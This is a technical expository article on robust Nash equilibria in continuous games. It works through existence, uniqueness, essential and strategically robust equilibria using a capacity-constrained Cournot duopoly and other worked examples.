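# Robust Nash equilibria in continuous games: definitions, existence and learning under payoff uncertainty and change

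## Continuous games and four kinds of uncertainty

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what several people or firms do at once. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, explain why the idea was so useful. A carmaker that wants to predict its rivals has to predict their predictions of it, then their predictions of those predictions, and so on without end. At an equilibrium this regress stops because everyone's forecast is correct.

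The definition covers one player deviating alone in a known, fixed game. But a real firm may have misjudged demand, its rival may make a mistake, its sales figures may be noisy, and the market may be different next year. Work on robust equilibria studies which equilibria survive these problems and whether players who adjust by trial and error reach them. Most of the older work deals with finite games, where each player picks from a finite list of actions. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* that auctions and most game-theoretic models in machine learning have a continuum of actions, where even defining a "small" change to a game takes some care.

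### The basic definitions

A continuous game has finitely many players, numbered 1 to N. Player i chooses a point x_i from a set X_i that is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The simplest case is an interval, such as a range of possible output levels. An action profile x = (x_1, …, x_N) lists everyone's choices, X is the set of all profiles, and x_{−i} is the choices of everyone except i. Each player i has a smooth payoff function u_i(x).

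The payoff gradient is the vector v(x) = (v_1(x), …, v_N(x)), where v_i is player i's marginal payoff, the derivative of u_i with respect to x_i with the other players' actions held fixed. Despite its name, v is usually not the gradient of any single function, because each entry comes from a different player's payoff.

A profile x* is a global Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every x_i in X_i,

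u_i(x*) ≥ u_i(x_i; x*_{−i}).

It is a local Nash equilibrium if the inequality holds for all x_i close enough to x*_i. Either way, no player can gain by edging from x*_i toward another feasible action, so no player's marginal payoff can be positive in any direction open to them. Adding this up over the players gives the first-order condition:

⟨v(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for all feasible x.

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. At an interior point, where every player can move in any direction, the condition implies v(x*) = 0. At the edge of the action space, the gradient can be nonzero as long as it points out of the space, because players cannot move that way.

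Every equilibrium, local or global, satisfies this condition. The converse needs concavity. If u_i is concave in player i's own action, its graph lies below its tangent, so

u_i(x_i; x*_{−i}) ≤ u_i(x*) + ⟨v_i(x*), x_i − x*_i⟩ ≤ u_i(x*),

and the first-order condition is then enough for a global equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions*, prove the equivalence for a slightly wider class of payoffs, the pseudo-concave ones. In such games local and global equilibria are the same thing.

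Without concavity, the first-order condition is necessary but not sufficient. A single player with payoff x² on the interval [−1, 1] has zero gradient at x = 0, which is the worst point available. With two players, the condition can hold even in a game that has no equilibrium. Let both choose from [−1, 1], and let player 1 receive (x_1 − x_2)² while player 2 receives −(x_1 − x_2)². Player 2 can gain by moving closer to player 1 unless x_2 = x_1, but when x_2 = x_1, any move by player 1 raises player 1's payoff. The game therefore has no equilibrium, global or local, although every point on the diagonal x_1 = x_2 satisfies the first-order condition.

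Points that satisfy the condition always exist. The usual proof applies Brouwer's theorem to the map that moves a profile x to x + v(x) and then to the nearest feasible point. The theorem guarantees that this map has a fixed point, and its fixed points are exactly the profiles that satisfy the condition. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) calls these profiles first-order Nash equilibria, and *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* (2025) calls them quasi-Nash equilibria. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) calls them local Nash equilibria, which is why a local equilibrium can be "guaranteed to exist" in one paper and fail to exist in another. The same paper notes that deciding whether a non-concave game has a Nash equilibrium is NP-hard.

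### Existence and uniqueness

*A social equilibrium existence theorem* (Debreu, 1952) proves that an equilibrium exists in a wide class of games, including games in which one player's choices limit what another may do, as when a shopper's budget depends on what an employer pays. When each player's action set is fixed, the theorem's conditions reduce to compact convex action sets and payoffs that are continuous in all players' actions and quasi-concave in the player's own action. Quasi-concave means that an action lying between two others is never worse than the worse of the two.

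The proof, as Dasgupta and Maskin present it, follows Nash's. It considers the set of player i's best replies to each combination of choices by the others. Compactness and continuity ensure that this set is nonempty, and quasi-concavity makes it convex. Continuity also ensures that if the others' choices converge, any limit of best replies to them is a best reply to their limit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a profile in which every player is playing a best reply to the others. Quasi-concavity is weaker than concavity and does not guarantee that a point satisfying the first-order condition is a maximum. For example, the payoff x³ on [−1, 1] is quasi-concave and has zero gradient at 0, but its maximum is at 1.

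Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, took payoffs concave in each player's own action, proved existence again, and then asked when the equilibrium is the only one. His condition now usually goes by the name of monotonicity. In the terms that Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Time-Varying Games*, use, a game is monotone if

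⟨v(x′) − v(x), x′ − x⟩ ≤ 0 for all profiles x and x′,

strictly monotone if the inequality is strict whenever x′ ≠ x, and strongly monotone if for some α > 0 the left side is at most −α‖x′ − x‖². Roughly, the payoff gradients pull any two profiles toward each other, and α is a lower bound on how hard. Any monotone game is automatically concave in each player's own action.

A strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium. If it had two, x* and x′, the first-order conditions would give ⟨v(x*), x′ − x*⟩ ≤ 0 and ⟨v(x′), x* − x′⟩ ≤ 0. Adding these gives ⟨v(x′) − v(x*), x′ − x*⟩ ≥ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity. Rosen also showed that if all players continuously adjust their actions along their own payoff gradients, they approach the unique equilibrium from any starting point.

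His original condition, diagonal strict concavity, is a little more general because it allows a positive weight on each player's term. It is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) gives a network pricing example where two bidders split a resource in proportion to their bids. The equilibrium is unique, but the standard second-derivative test for Rosen's condition fails for every choice of weights.

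### The capacity duopoly

Two firms sell the same good. Each chooses an output x_i between 0 and a capacity limit K, the price is 13 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. This is a small instance of Cournot competition, the standard model of firms that compete on quantity; Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games*, set out the general version with capacity limits. Firm i's profit and marginal profit are

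u_i = x_i(12 − x_i − x_j) and v_i = 12 − 2x_i − x_j.

Profit is concave in the firm's own output, so the first-order condition settles everything. The game is also strongly monotone. If two profiles differ by d = (d_1, d_2), the left side of the monotonicity inequality is

−2d_1² − 2d_1d_2 − 2d_2² = −(d_1² + d_2²) − (d_1 + d_2)²,

which is at most −‖d‖², with equality when d_1 = −d_2. So α = 1, and for every K there is exactly one equilibrium. (Not every Cournot market is so tidy. Mertikopoulos and Zhou let the firms differ in how strongly their output moves the price, drew those strengths at random, and found that their second-derivative test for a unique equilibrium succeeded only 65% to 75% of the time.)

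Setting both marginal profits to zero gives x_1 = x_2 = 4. If K is 4 or more, that is the equilibrium. If K is smaller, both firms produce at capacity and would still like to expand.

| Capacity K | Equilibrium | Payoff gradient there | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (4, 4), interior | (0, 0) | 5 | 16 |
| 4 | (4, 4), corner | (0, 0) | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | (3, 3), corner | (3, 3) | 7 | 18 |

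The firms earn more under the tightest limit because it holds their total output to 6, which is what a monopolist would choose. The third column is the important one for robustness. With K = 3 the first-order condition is 3(x_1 + x_2 − 6) ≤ 0, and it holds strictly at every feasible profile except the equilibrium. With K = 4 the equilibrium is also at a corner, but each firm would still produce 4 without the limit.

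### Four ways to be uncertain

**Wrong payoffs.** Suppose the price is 13 + δ minus total output, but the equilibrium was calculated using 13. With K = 6, the true equilibrium output is 4 + δ/3 for each firm, so an error of 0.3 in demand changes each firm's output by 0.1. With K = 3, the equilibrium does not change unless δ is below −3. With K = 4, the firms stay at 4 if δ is positive, but cut output if δ is even slightly negative.

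**Unexpected behaviour by others.** Here the payoffs are right, but the rival doesn't play its part of the equilibrium. Lotidis and colleagues trace this concern to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who wanted a theory of rational behaviour to cover situations in which the other players are irrational. With K = 6, a firm that keeps producing 4 units while its rival produces x_j earns (x_j − 4)²/4 less than it would with its best reply. If the rival produces 6 units, the firm's profit falls from 16 to 8, and even its best reply would have earned only 9.

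With K = 3 or K = 4, producing at capacity is a firm's best choice whatever its rival does. The firm's marginal profit at capacity is 6 − x_j when K = 3 and 4 − x_j when K = 4, and neither can be negative because the rival faces the same limit. The K = 4 equilibrium is therefore completely robust to deviations by the rival, even though the slightest overestimate of demand upsets it, so one kind of robustness does not imply the other.

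**Noisy feedback while learning.** The firms may not know the profit function, and may instead adjust by raising output when marginal profit looks positive and cutting it when it looks negative. Mertikopoulos and Zhou model what a player observes as the true marginal payoff plus an error that averages zero. The error can come from bad measurement, an unreliable communication channel, or payoffs that are themselves averages over chance events. Suppose the 13 in the demand function becomes 12 or 14 each day with equal probability. At the K = 3 equilibrium, each firm then observes a marginal profit of 2 or 4, and both are reasons to stay at capacity. At the K = 6 equilibrium, it observes +1 or −1, which is pure noise, and a firm that reacts to each reading will drift away from the equilibrium. At K = 4, only the low-demand days move it away. How far it drifts, and whether it returns, depends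 on the learning rule, which turns the firm's past readings into an output. Bravo and colleagues study a harder case, in which players observe only the profit they made and have to estimate the marginal profit from that.

**A game that changes.** Demand can also change over time, so that the price in period t is a_t minus total output. With K = 6, each firm's equilibrium output in period t is (a_t − 1)/3, as long as that is below capacity, and the best the firms can do is follow it as it moves. Duvocelle and colleagues separate games that settle down to a limit, where convergence still makes sense, from games that never settle, where only the players' distance from the moving equilibrium can be measured. Small changes can also add up. The K = 3 equilibrium survives any single shortfall in demand of up to 3, but if demand falls by 0.1 a year, after 31 years the firms no longer want to produce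 at capacity, even though each year's change was small.

### Staying put, shifting, disappearing

When payoffs change slightly, an equilibrium may stay exactly where it was, as with K = 3, or shift slightly, as with K = 6. Strategic robustness is the more demanding notion, under which the equilibrium must stay exactly where it was in every sufficiently close game. Under the older notion of an essential equilibrium, it may shift slightly. Both responses can occur in one game. If firm 1 can make at most 3 units and firm 2 at most 6, the equilibrium is (3, 4.5), and a small change in demand changes firm 2's output but not firm 1's.

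An equilibrium can also vanish, though the duopoly does not show this. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014) gives an example in which Betty and Sue occupy adjoining rooms and each pays a heating cost that depends on the other's action. Betty's cost is u_1²/2 − u_1u_2 and Sue's is u_2²/2 − u_1u_2, where u_1 and u_2 are now their actions. Each does best by matching the other, so every point with u_1 = u_2 is an equilibrium. If Betty's cost becomes u_1²/2 − a·u_1u_2, with a anything other than 1, only the equilibrium at (0, 0) remains. The actions in the example can be any real number, but equilibria can vanish even if the actions are confined to [−1, 1]. With a = 0.99, the equilibrium at (1, 1) is gone and the nearest one is at the origin.

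Debreu's theorem still guarantees at least one equilibrium in that case, because the game is concave and its action sets are compact. Without concavity, a small change in payoffs can remove every equilibrium. Suppose player 1's payoff in the game of pursuit on [−1, 1] is ε(x_1 − x_2)². At ε = 0 player 1 is indifferent and every point on the diagonal is an equilibrium, but for any positive ε there are none. Strong monotonicity prevents both problems in the duopoly. With α = 1, a slight change in the marginal profits can move its equilibrium only slightly.

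## Equilibria that shift slightly when payoffs change

When a model's payoffs are slightly wrong, its equilibrium is usually slightly wrong too, which does little harm as long as the true game has an equilibrium nearby. In 1962 W. T. Wu and J. H. Jiang defined an equilibrium of a finite game as essential if every game with nearly the same payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (Yu, 1999) extended the definition to games with infinitely many actions.

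### Essential equilibria

The definition needs a distance between games. Carbonell-Nicolau (2010), in *Essential equilibria in normal-form games*, fixes the players and their action sets, takes the largest difference between the two versions of each player's payoff, and adds these up:

d(u, ũ) = Σ_i max_x |u_i(x) − ũ_i(x)|.

An equilibrium x* is essential relative to a class of games, such as those with quasi-concave payoffs, if for every radius r > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every game in the class within δ of the original has an equilibrium within r of x*. The class matters because nearby games outside it may have no equilibrium, as in the game of pursuit on [−1, 1].

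If a game has only one equilibrium, and the nearby games in the class all have at least one, then the equilibrium is essential. If the payoffs of a sequence of games converge to those of the original, any sequence of their equilibria has a convergent subsequence, because the action space is compact. The equilibrium inequalities carry over to the limit, so the limit is the original game's only equilibrium. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) uses this argument for finite games. It also applies to the capacity duopoly, whose single equilibrium is therefore essential among concave games for every K.

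When a game has several equilibria, the argument shows only that the equilibria picked from the games with changed payoffs approach one of them. Consider a single player who chooses x from [−1, 1] and receives 0 for every choice, so every action is an equilibrium. If the payoff changes to δx, with δ small and positive, the only equilibrium is x = 1. If it changes to −δx, the only equilibrium is x = −1. No equilibrium of the original game is close to an equilibrium in both cases, so none is essential.

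As payoffs vary, the set of equilibria can suddenly grow at a particular game, as it does here at δ = 0, but a theorem of the topologist M. K. Fort implies that such jumps occur only at a sparse set of games. Dán (2025) outlines in the course slides *Lecture 04* how Wu and Jiang used Fort's work. They identified each finite game with a continuous map whose fixed points are the game's equilibria, then applied Fort's result on which fixed points survive small changes to a map. They concluded that in generic finite games every equilibrium is essential. Yu proved the analogue for games with continuous payoffs, and Carbonell-Nicolau for some games with discontinuous payoffs.

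### Refinements for finite games

The essential equilibrium is a "refinement", a definition that selects some Nash equilibria and discards others. Most refinements were designed for finite games, and van Damme's long survey, *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), covers only those. In an example from Dán's slides, one player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

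| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| M | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

The equilibria are (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R), but the row player has reason to play T only if certain that the column player will choose L. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975) deals with such cases by defining an equilibrium as perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in versions of the game where players occasionally choose every action by mistake. Once the column player sometimes plays C or R, M is better than both T and B, so only (M, C) is perfect.

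It is also the only essential equilibrium of the three. If the row player gets any extra amount at (M, L), T is never a best reply. If they get slightly less than 2 at (B, R), M beats B against any strategy close to R. Rare mistakes change expected payoffs only slightly, so every essential equilibrium of a finite game is perfect. This result is harder to establish with infinitely many actions, but Carbonell-Nicolau (2014), in *On essential, (strictly) perfect equilibria*, identifies some classes of games in which it holds generically.

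*Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) narrowed the set further with proper equilibria, in which players make more harmful mistakes much less often than less harmful ones. Perfect and proper equilibria always exist in finite games, but essential ones may not, as the example of the indifferent player shows. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) therefore looked for robust sets of equilibria instead of single robust equilibria. A connected set of equilibria is hyperstable if every small change in payoffs leaves an equilibrium near the set, and if this also holds in any game made by adding duplicate strategies.

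Checking every such game directly is infeasible. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Pahl and Pimienta, 2025) proves that for generic two-player games with a specified order of moves, a connected component of equilibria is hyperstable exactly when its index, an integer from fixed-point theory, is not zero. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter a subgame with a strict equilibrium that gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1. The indices of the components add up to 1, and a strict equilibrium has index 1. The only other component, in which player 1 stays out, therefore has index 0 and is not hyperstable.

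### Differential and non-degenerate equilibria

In smooth games, calculus gives a direct test for strict local Nash equilibria and also shows which way an equilibrium moves when payoffs change. Ratliff and colleagues call a profile x* a differential Nash equilibrium if, at x*, every player's marginal payoff is zero and every player's payoff curves downward in their own action. For one-dimensional actions, the second condition means that the second derivative of u_i with respect to x_i is negative; with more dimensions, the matrix of second derivatives must be negative definite. If player i alone changes a one-dimensional action by a small amount d, their payoff changes by about half the second derivative times d², which is a loss, so x* is a strict local Nash equilibrium.

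The converse doesn't hold, since −x⁴ has a strict maximum at 0 but its second derivative there is zero. The test is practical because it needs only derivatives at one point, while the definition of a local equilibrium involves infinitely many possible deviations.

The test checks each player separately, which isn't enough to determine how the equilibrium responds to errors. That response depends on the matrix J of derivatives of the payoff gradient at x*. With one-dimensional actions, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which player i's marginal payoff changes with player j's action. Ratliff and colleagues call a differential equilibrium non-degenerate if J is invertible. Such an equilibrium survives small payoff changes, by the following argument.

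Suppose the true payoff gradient is v(x) + s·w(x), where w is the pattern of the error and s its size. An equilibrium near x* has to solve v(x) + s·w(x) = 0. For x close to x*, v(x) is approximately J(x − x*), so the equation is approximately

J(x − x*) + s·w(x*) = 0, with solution x ≈ x* − s·J⁻¹w(x*).

If J is invertible, the implicit function theorem justifies this approximation. For every small enough s, exactly one solution exists near x*, and it varies smoothly with s. The second derivatives also vary continuously, so each payoff still curves downward at the new point, making it a differential equilibrium of the new game. Ratliff and colleagues call this property structural stability and extend it from errors of a fixed pattern to all nearby games.

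"Nearby" here has to mean close in payoffs and in their first and second derivatives. Suppose one player has payoff −x²/2, and so marginal payoff −x. Adding 0.1·sin(100x) to the marginal payoff changes it by at most 0.1, but it is now zero at several points near 0, and x = 0 has become a local minimum of the payoff. An equilibrium still exists close to 0, but it is no longer unique.

### Betty and Sue

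Positive curvature in each player's own cost does not guarantee an isolated equilibrium. In the game between Betty and Sue, each does best by matching the other. Betty's cost is u_1²/2 − u_1u_2 and Sue's is u_2²/2 − u_1u_2. Each cost has second derivative 1 in the player's own choice, so every point on the line u_1 = u_2 is a differential equilibrium.

If Betty's cost is u_1²/2 − a·u_1u_2 instead, the two best replies are

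Betty: u_1 = a·u_2, Sue: u_2 = u_1.

These are two straight lines through the origin. If a = 1 they coincide, and for any other a, even 0.999 or 1.001, they cross only at (0, 0). In terms of marginal payoffs, the matrix J is

| | change in u_1 | change in u_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Betty's marginal payoff | −1 | a |
| Sue's marginal payoff | 1 | −1 |

and its determinant is 1 − a, so the equilibria are degenerate exactly when a = 1.

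A different payoff error removes all of these equilibria if actions are unbounded. If a = 1 but Betty has an extra cost ε·u_1, her best reply is u_1 = u_2 − ε while Sue's is still u_2 = u_1. For any ε other than 0, these lines are parallel and no equilibrium exists. If both players instead choose from [−1, 1], an equilibrium exists only where the limit stops Betty from moving away from Sue's action, which is (−1, −1) for positive ε and (1, 1) for negative ε. An arbitrarily small error thus leaves only one end of the line, and its sign determines which, so no equilibrium on the line is essential.

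Non-degeneracy can also hold by a small margin. With a = 0.99 and unbounded actions, the extra cost ε·u_1 moves the equilibrium from 0 to −100ε for each player. The equilibrium is structurally stable, but an error of 0.01 in the estimate of Betty's marginal cost changes each player's predicted equilibrium action by 1.

### What "almost all games" means

Ratliff and colleagues note that degeneracy is exceptional, because when actions have finitely many dimensions, every local equilibrium is differential and non-degenerate in an open and dense set of games. This does not imply the same for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because they are a negligible part of the space of all games. Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020) prove the corresponding result for zero-sum games in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria*.

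A two-player zero-sum game is defined by a single function f, which player 1 minimizes and player 2 maximizes. If the players' actions have m coordinates in total, setting all the first derivatives of f to zero gives m equations in m unknowns. Requiring a matrix of second derivatives to be singular at the solution adds at least one more equation, and m + 1 equations in m unknowns have no solution unless f is special. Mazumdar and Ratliff make this counting argument rigorous.

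They also show that the second step of the test is unnecessary in zero-sum games, since every differential equilibrium is non-degenerate. For example, when f = x²/2 + bxy − y²/2, the interaction term enters the two players' marginal payoffs with opposite signs, so the determinant of J is 1 + b², which is never zero. In Betty and Sue's game, the interaction has the same sign for both players, so it can cancel the effect of their own curvature and make the determinant zero.

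"Almost all" can be meant in terms of probability or topology. A finite game of a given size is a list of payoffs, so we can measure the volume of a set of such games. Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, proves that the finite games with an even or infinite number of equilibria form a closed set of measure zero. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the chance of drawing such a game is zero.

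Smooth payoff functions can't be listed with finitely many numbers, and their space has no comparable notion of volume, so the results for continuous games are topological. A set of games is dense if an arbitrarily small change can turn any game into one in the set, and open if each game in the set stays there under small enough changes. An open and dense set can still be tiny. For example, suppose we list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 and put an interval of length 0.005 around the first, 0.0025 around the second, and so on, halving each time. The union of these intervals is open and dense, but its total length is at most 0.01. Mazumdar and Ratliff write that their theorem rules out only a "measure zero set" of games, but they prove the topological statement.

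Neither version implies that the games people study are typical. Mazumdar and Ratliff give the bilinear game f = xy as an exception. Its equilibrium at (0, 0) is not differential, because neither player's payoff is curved in their own action. If f changes to xy − εx²/2, player 1's cost curves downward in x, so player 1 gains by moving away from x = 0 in at least one direction whatever y is, and no local equilibrium remains.

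Bilinear payoffs are common, since every two-player finite zero-sum game has them once players can randomize. Mazumdar and Ratliff simulated rock-paper-scissors with players who adjust numerical weights that determine how often they play each action. In the original game, player 1 cycled around the equilibrium of playing each action a third of the time. With an added curvature term with coefficient 0.001, player 1 moved away from it and ended up always playing the same action.

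The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is essential among finite games because the game has no other equilibrium. If only the numbers in the payoff table can be slightly wrong, the equilibrium probabilities shift slightly. But if the payoffs might also be slightly curved in a player's own probabilities, the equilibrium can vanish. Whether an equilibrium is robust therefore depends on which errors are possible in a particular model, which a genericity theorem can't settle.

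Genericity also doesn't guarantee that a game has an equilibrium of the desired kind. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of players doing something else can't displace it. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues, 2026) uses models of interacting species to construct open sets of symmetric two-player games with no evolutionarily stable strategy that mixes all the available actions. Because these sets are open, a small enough change in payoffs won't create one.

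### How far the equilibrium moves

Structural stability guarantees survival under small enough changes but puts no number on "small enough". In a strongly monotone game there is an explicit bound. Let v be the payoff gradient of a game that is strongly monotone with constant α, and let ṽ be the gradient of another game on the same action sets. Suppose the gradient distance between them is at most ε, so that ‖v(x) − ṽ(x)‖ ≤ ε at every profile x. Let x* be the equilibrium of the first game and x̃ any equilibrium of the second. Strong monotonicity gives

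α‖x̃ − x*‖² ≤ ⟨v(x*) − v(x̃), x̃ − x*⟩.

Since x* is an equilibrium of the first game, ⟨v(x*), x̃ − x*⟩ ≤ 0, and the right side is at most ⟨v(x̃), x* − x̃⟩. Since x̃ is an equilibrium of the second, ⟨ṽ(x̃), x* − x̃⟩ ≤ 0, and subtracting this quantity can only increase the total. So

α‖x̃ − x*‖² ≤ ⟨v(x̃) − ṽ(x̃), x* − x̃⟩ ≤ ε‖x̃ − x*‖,

and therefore ‖x̃ − x*‖ ≤ ε/α.

Only one of the two games has to be strongly monotone. Every equilibrium of the other game, local or global, lies within ε/α of x*, even if that game is not concave. The proof also covers equilibria at corners and edges, because it uses only the first-order condition.

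The bound requires the gradients to be close. If only the payoffs are close, the equilibrium can move much further. For a single player with payoff −x²/2, payoff errors of up to 0.01 can move the best action by almost 0.2. Close gradients do imply close payoffs on a bounded action space, apart from terms that depend only on the other players' actions, which don't affect anyone's choice. An essential equilibrium therefore also survives, with at most a slight shift, when the gradient distance is small.

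For the duopoly with K = 6, suppose firm 1's unit cost rises from 1 to 1 + ε. Its marginal profit falls by ε at every profile and firm 2's doesn't change, so the gradient distance is ε. The new equilibrium solves

12 − ε − 2x_1 − x_2 = 0 and 12 − x_1 − 2x_2 = 0,

which gives (4 − 2ε/3, 4 + ε/3). Firm 1 produces less, and firm 2 makes up half of the difference. The equilibrium has moved a distance of √5·ε/3, or about 0.75ε, and since α = 1 the bound is ε. The formula holds until ε = 6, when firm 1 shuts down and firm 2 produces 6 units.

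Some errors reach the bound. If firm 1's cost rises by e while firm 2's falls by e, the equilibrium is (4 − e, 4 + e), and both the gradient distance and the shift are √2·e. If both costs rise by e, each firm's output falls by e/3, so the shift is a third of the bound. The duopoly is most sensitive to errors in the difference between the firms' costs, because each firm expands when the other contracts.

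In an example from Ratliff and colleagues, a central planner can choose α. The planner wants both Betty and Sue to play τ, and adds a charge of c(u_i − τ)²/2 to each player's cost. For positive c, the game is strongly monotone with α = c, and (τ, τ) is its only equilibrium. Suppose the planner has overlooked an extra cost of 0.1 per unit for Betty. The equilibrium then moves to about (τ − 0.07, τ − 0.03) if c = 1, and to about (τ − 0.52, τ − 0.48) if c = 0.1. If c is between −1 and 0, (τ, τ) is still a non-degenerate equilibrium, but players who follow their own gradients will generally move away from it.

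At a corner the ε/α bound still holds but the implicit-function formula may not, because Ratliff and colleagues' analysis assumes players can move in every direction. With K = 4, the duopoly equilibrium is at (4, 4) with zero marginal profits and the same J as before, so the formula again predicts (4 − 2ε/3, 4 + ε/3) when firm 1's cost rises by ε. But firm 2 can't produce more than 4, so the actual equilibrium is (4 − ε/2, 4). If firm 1's cost falls instead, neither firm can expand, so the equilibrium stays at (4, 4).

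## Equilibria that do not move when payoffs change

With a capacity of 3, the duopoly's equilibrium stays at (3, 3) after any small change in either firm's cost. Lotidis and colleagues call an equilibrium strategically robust if the same point remains an equilibrium in every sufficiently close game. They work with local equilibria, so in this section "equilibrium" means a local equilibrium unless stated otherwise.

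The definition depends on what "close" means. If two games are close whenever their payoffs are close, no equilibrium of any continuous game is strategically robust.

### Why close payoffs are not enough

Take K = 3. At (3, 3) each firm's marginal profit is 3. Now suppose firm 1 has an extra cost that the original model left out:

ε·exp(6(x_1 − 3)/ε),

where ε is a small positive number. Since x_1 is never more than 3, the exponent is never positive, and the cost is never more than ε. If ε = 0.01, the extra cost is 0.01 when firm 1 produces 3 units, and only 0.000025 when it produces 2.99. It might be the wear on a machine that is running flat out.

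The extra marginal cost is 6·exp(6(x_1 − 3)/ε), which equals 6 at x_1 = 3 for every ε. Firm 1's marginal profit at the corner therefore falls from 3 to −3, so the firm gains by producing slightly less. The point (3, 3) is no longer an equilibrium, however small ε is.

This is an instance of a general recipe from Lotidis and colleagues. Suppose that at an equilibrium x* some player i would lose, to first order, by moving toward some other action. Subtract

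ε·exp(2⟨v_i(x*), x_i − x*_i⟩/ε)

from that player's payoff. The first-order condition guarantees that the exponent is at most zero, so the payoff changes by at most ε. But player i's payoff gradient at x* changes from v_i(x*) to −v_i(x*), and the losing move becomes a profitable one.

The recipe doesn't work if no player's move has a first-order effect on their own payoff, as at an interior equilibrium. A small linear term then moves the equilibrium. With K = 6, adding ε(x_1 − 4)/6 to firm 1's profit changes that profit by less than ε but raises firm 1's marginal profit at (4, 4) from 0 to ε/6. Firm 1 produces more, and the equilibrium moves to (4 + ε/9, 4 − ε/18).

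Every equilibrium falls under one of these two cases, so Lotidis and colleagues conclude that an arbitrarily small change in one player's payoff can make any equilibrium of any continuous game stop being one. This is true even in concave games, because both changes leave a concave payoff concave.

The problem with the exponential doesn't arise in finite games, because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities and so can't bend sharply near one point. If no entry in the payoff table changes by more than ε, the gain from switching between two actions changes by at most 2ε. With a continuum of actions, a small change to the payoff function can still be very steep somewhere.

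### Gradient distance

Lotidis and colleagues therefore compare marginal payoffs. Let G and G̃ be two games with the same players and the same action sets, and let v and ṽ be their payoff gradients. The gradient distance between them is

dist(G, G̃) = max over all profiles x of ‖v(x) − ṽ(x)‖.

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, though any other norm would also work. An equilibrium x* of G is strategically robust if, for some ε > 0, it is also an equilibrium of every game G̃ with dist(G, G̃) < ε.

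The extra cost in the K = 3 example puts the new game at a gradient distance of 6 from the old one, however small ε is. (The gradient changes by exactly twice its original size under Lotidis and colleagues' own formula, although they describe it as growing without limit. Their argument needs only that the distance doesn't shrink to zero.) The linear term in the K = 6 example creates a gradient distance of only ε/6, so it counts as a small change, and the equilibrium at (4, 4) is not strategically robust.

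Gradient distance also ignores payoff terms that depend only on the other players' actions. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, use a distance for finite games that ignores them too, the "maximum pairwise difference". It is the largest discrepancy between the two games in a single player's gain from switching actions. If it is zero, the games have the same Nash equilibria, as *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) points out.

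That measure would not make the definition work in continuous games. The extra cost with K = 3 changes firm 1's gain from any switch by at most ε, yet it destroys the equilibrium. Gradient distance in effect measures how much a payoff change alters the gain per unit moved. A discrepancy of 0.01 in the gain is negligible when firm 1 considers a cut of one unit, but decisive when it considers a cut of a thousandth of a unit.

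### Tangent and polar cones

Whether an equilibrium is strategically robust depends on the shape of the action space around it. The tangent cone at a point x*, written TC(x*), contains all the directions in which players can move from x* without leaving the action space, along with the limits of such directions. The polar cone, PC(x*), contains all the gradients that make none of those moves profitable:

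PC(x*) = {y : ⟨y, z⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in TC(x*)}.

In these terms the first-order condition for an equilibrium is just that v(x*) lies in PC(x*).

For the duopoly, we can draw both cones in the plane with firm 1's output on the horizontal axis and firm 2's on the vertical. At the top right corner of the square of feasible outputs, the firms can move left, down, or anywhere in between. The tangent cone is that quarter of the plane, and the polar cone is the opposite quarter, pointing up and to the right. On the right-hand edge, away from the corners, firm 1 can only move left but firm 2 can move both ways, so the tangent cone is a half-plane and the polar cone is a single ray pointing right. In the interior, every direction is feasible, so the polar cone contains only the zero gradient.

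| Capacities | Equilibrium | Polar cone | Payoff gradient | Strategically robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | (4, 4), interior | the point (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| 3 and 6 | (3, 4.5), edge | a ray: (a, 0) with a ≥ 0 | (1.5, 0) | no |
| 4 and 4 | (4, 4), corner | a quarter-plane: (a, b) with a, b ≥ 0 | (0, 0), at its tip | no |
| 3 and 3 | (3, 3), corner | the same quarter-plane | (3, 3), well inside | yes |

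A small change in payoffs moves the gradient slightly, and the equilibrium survives if the gradient is still in the polar cone. In the first two rows the cone has no interior, so a small move in almost any direction takes the gradient out of it. In the third row the cone is wide, but the gradient is at its tip, so some small changes still move it out. Only the last row has the gradient in the cone's interior, where it stays after any sufficiently small change.

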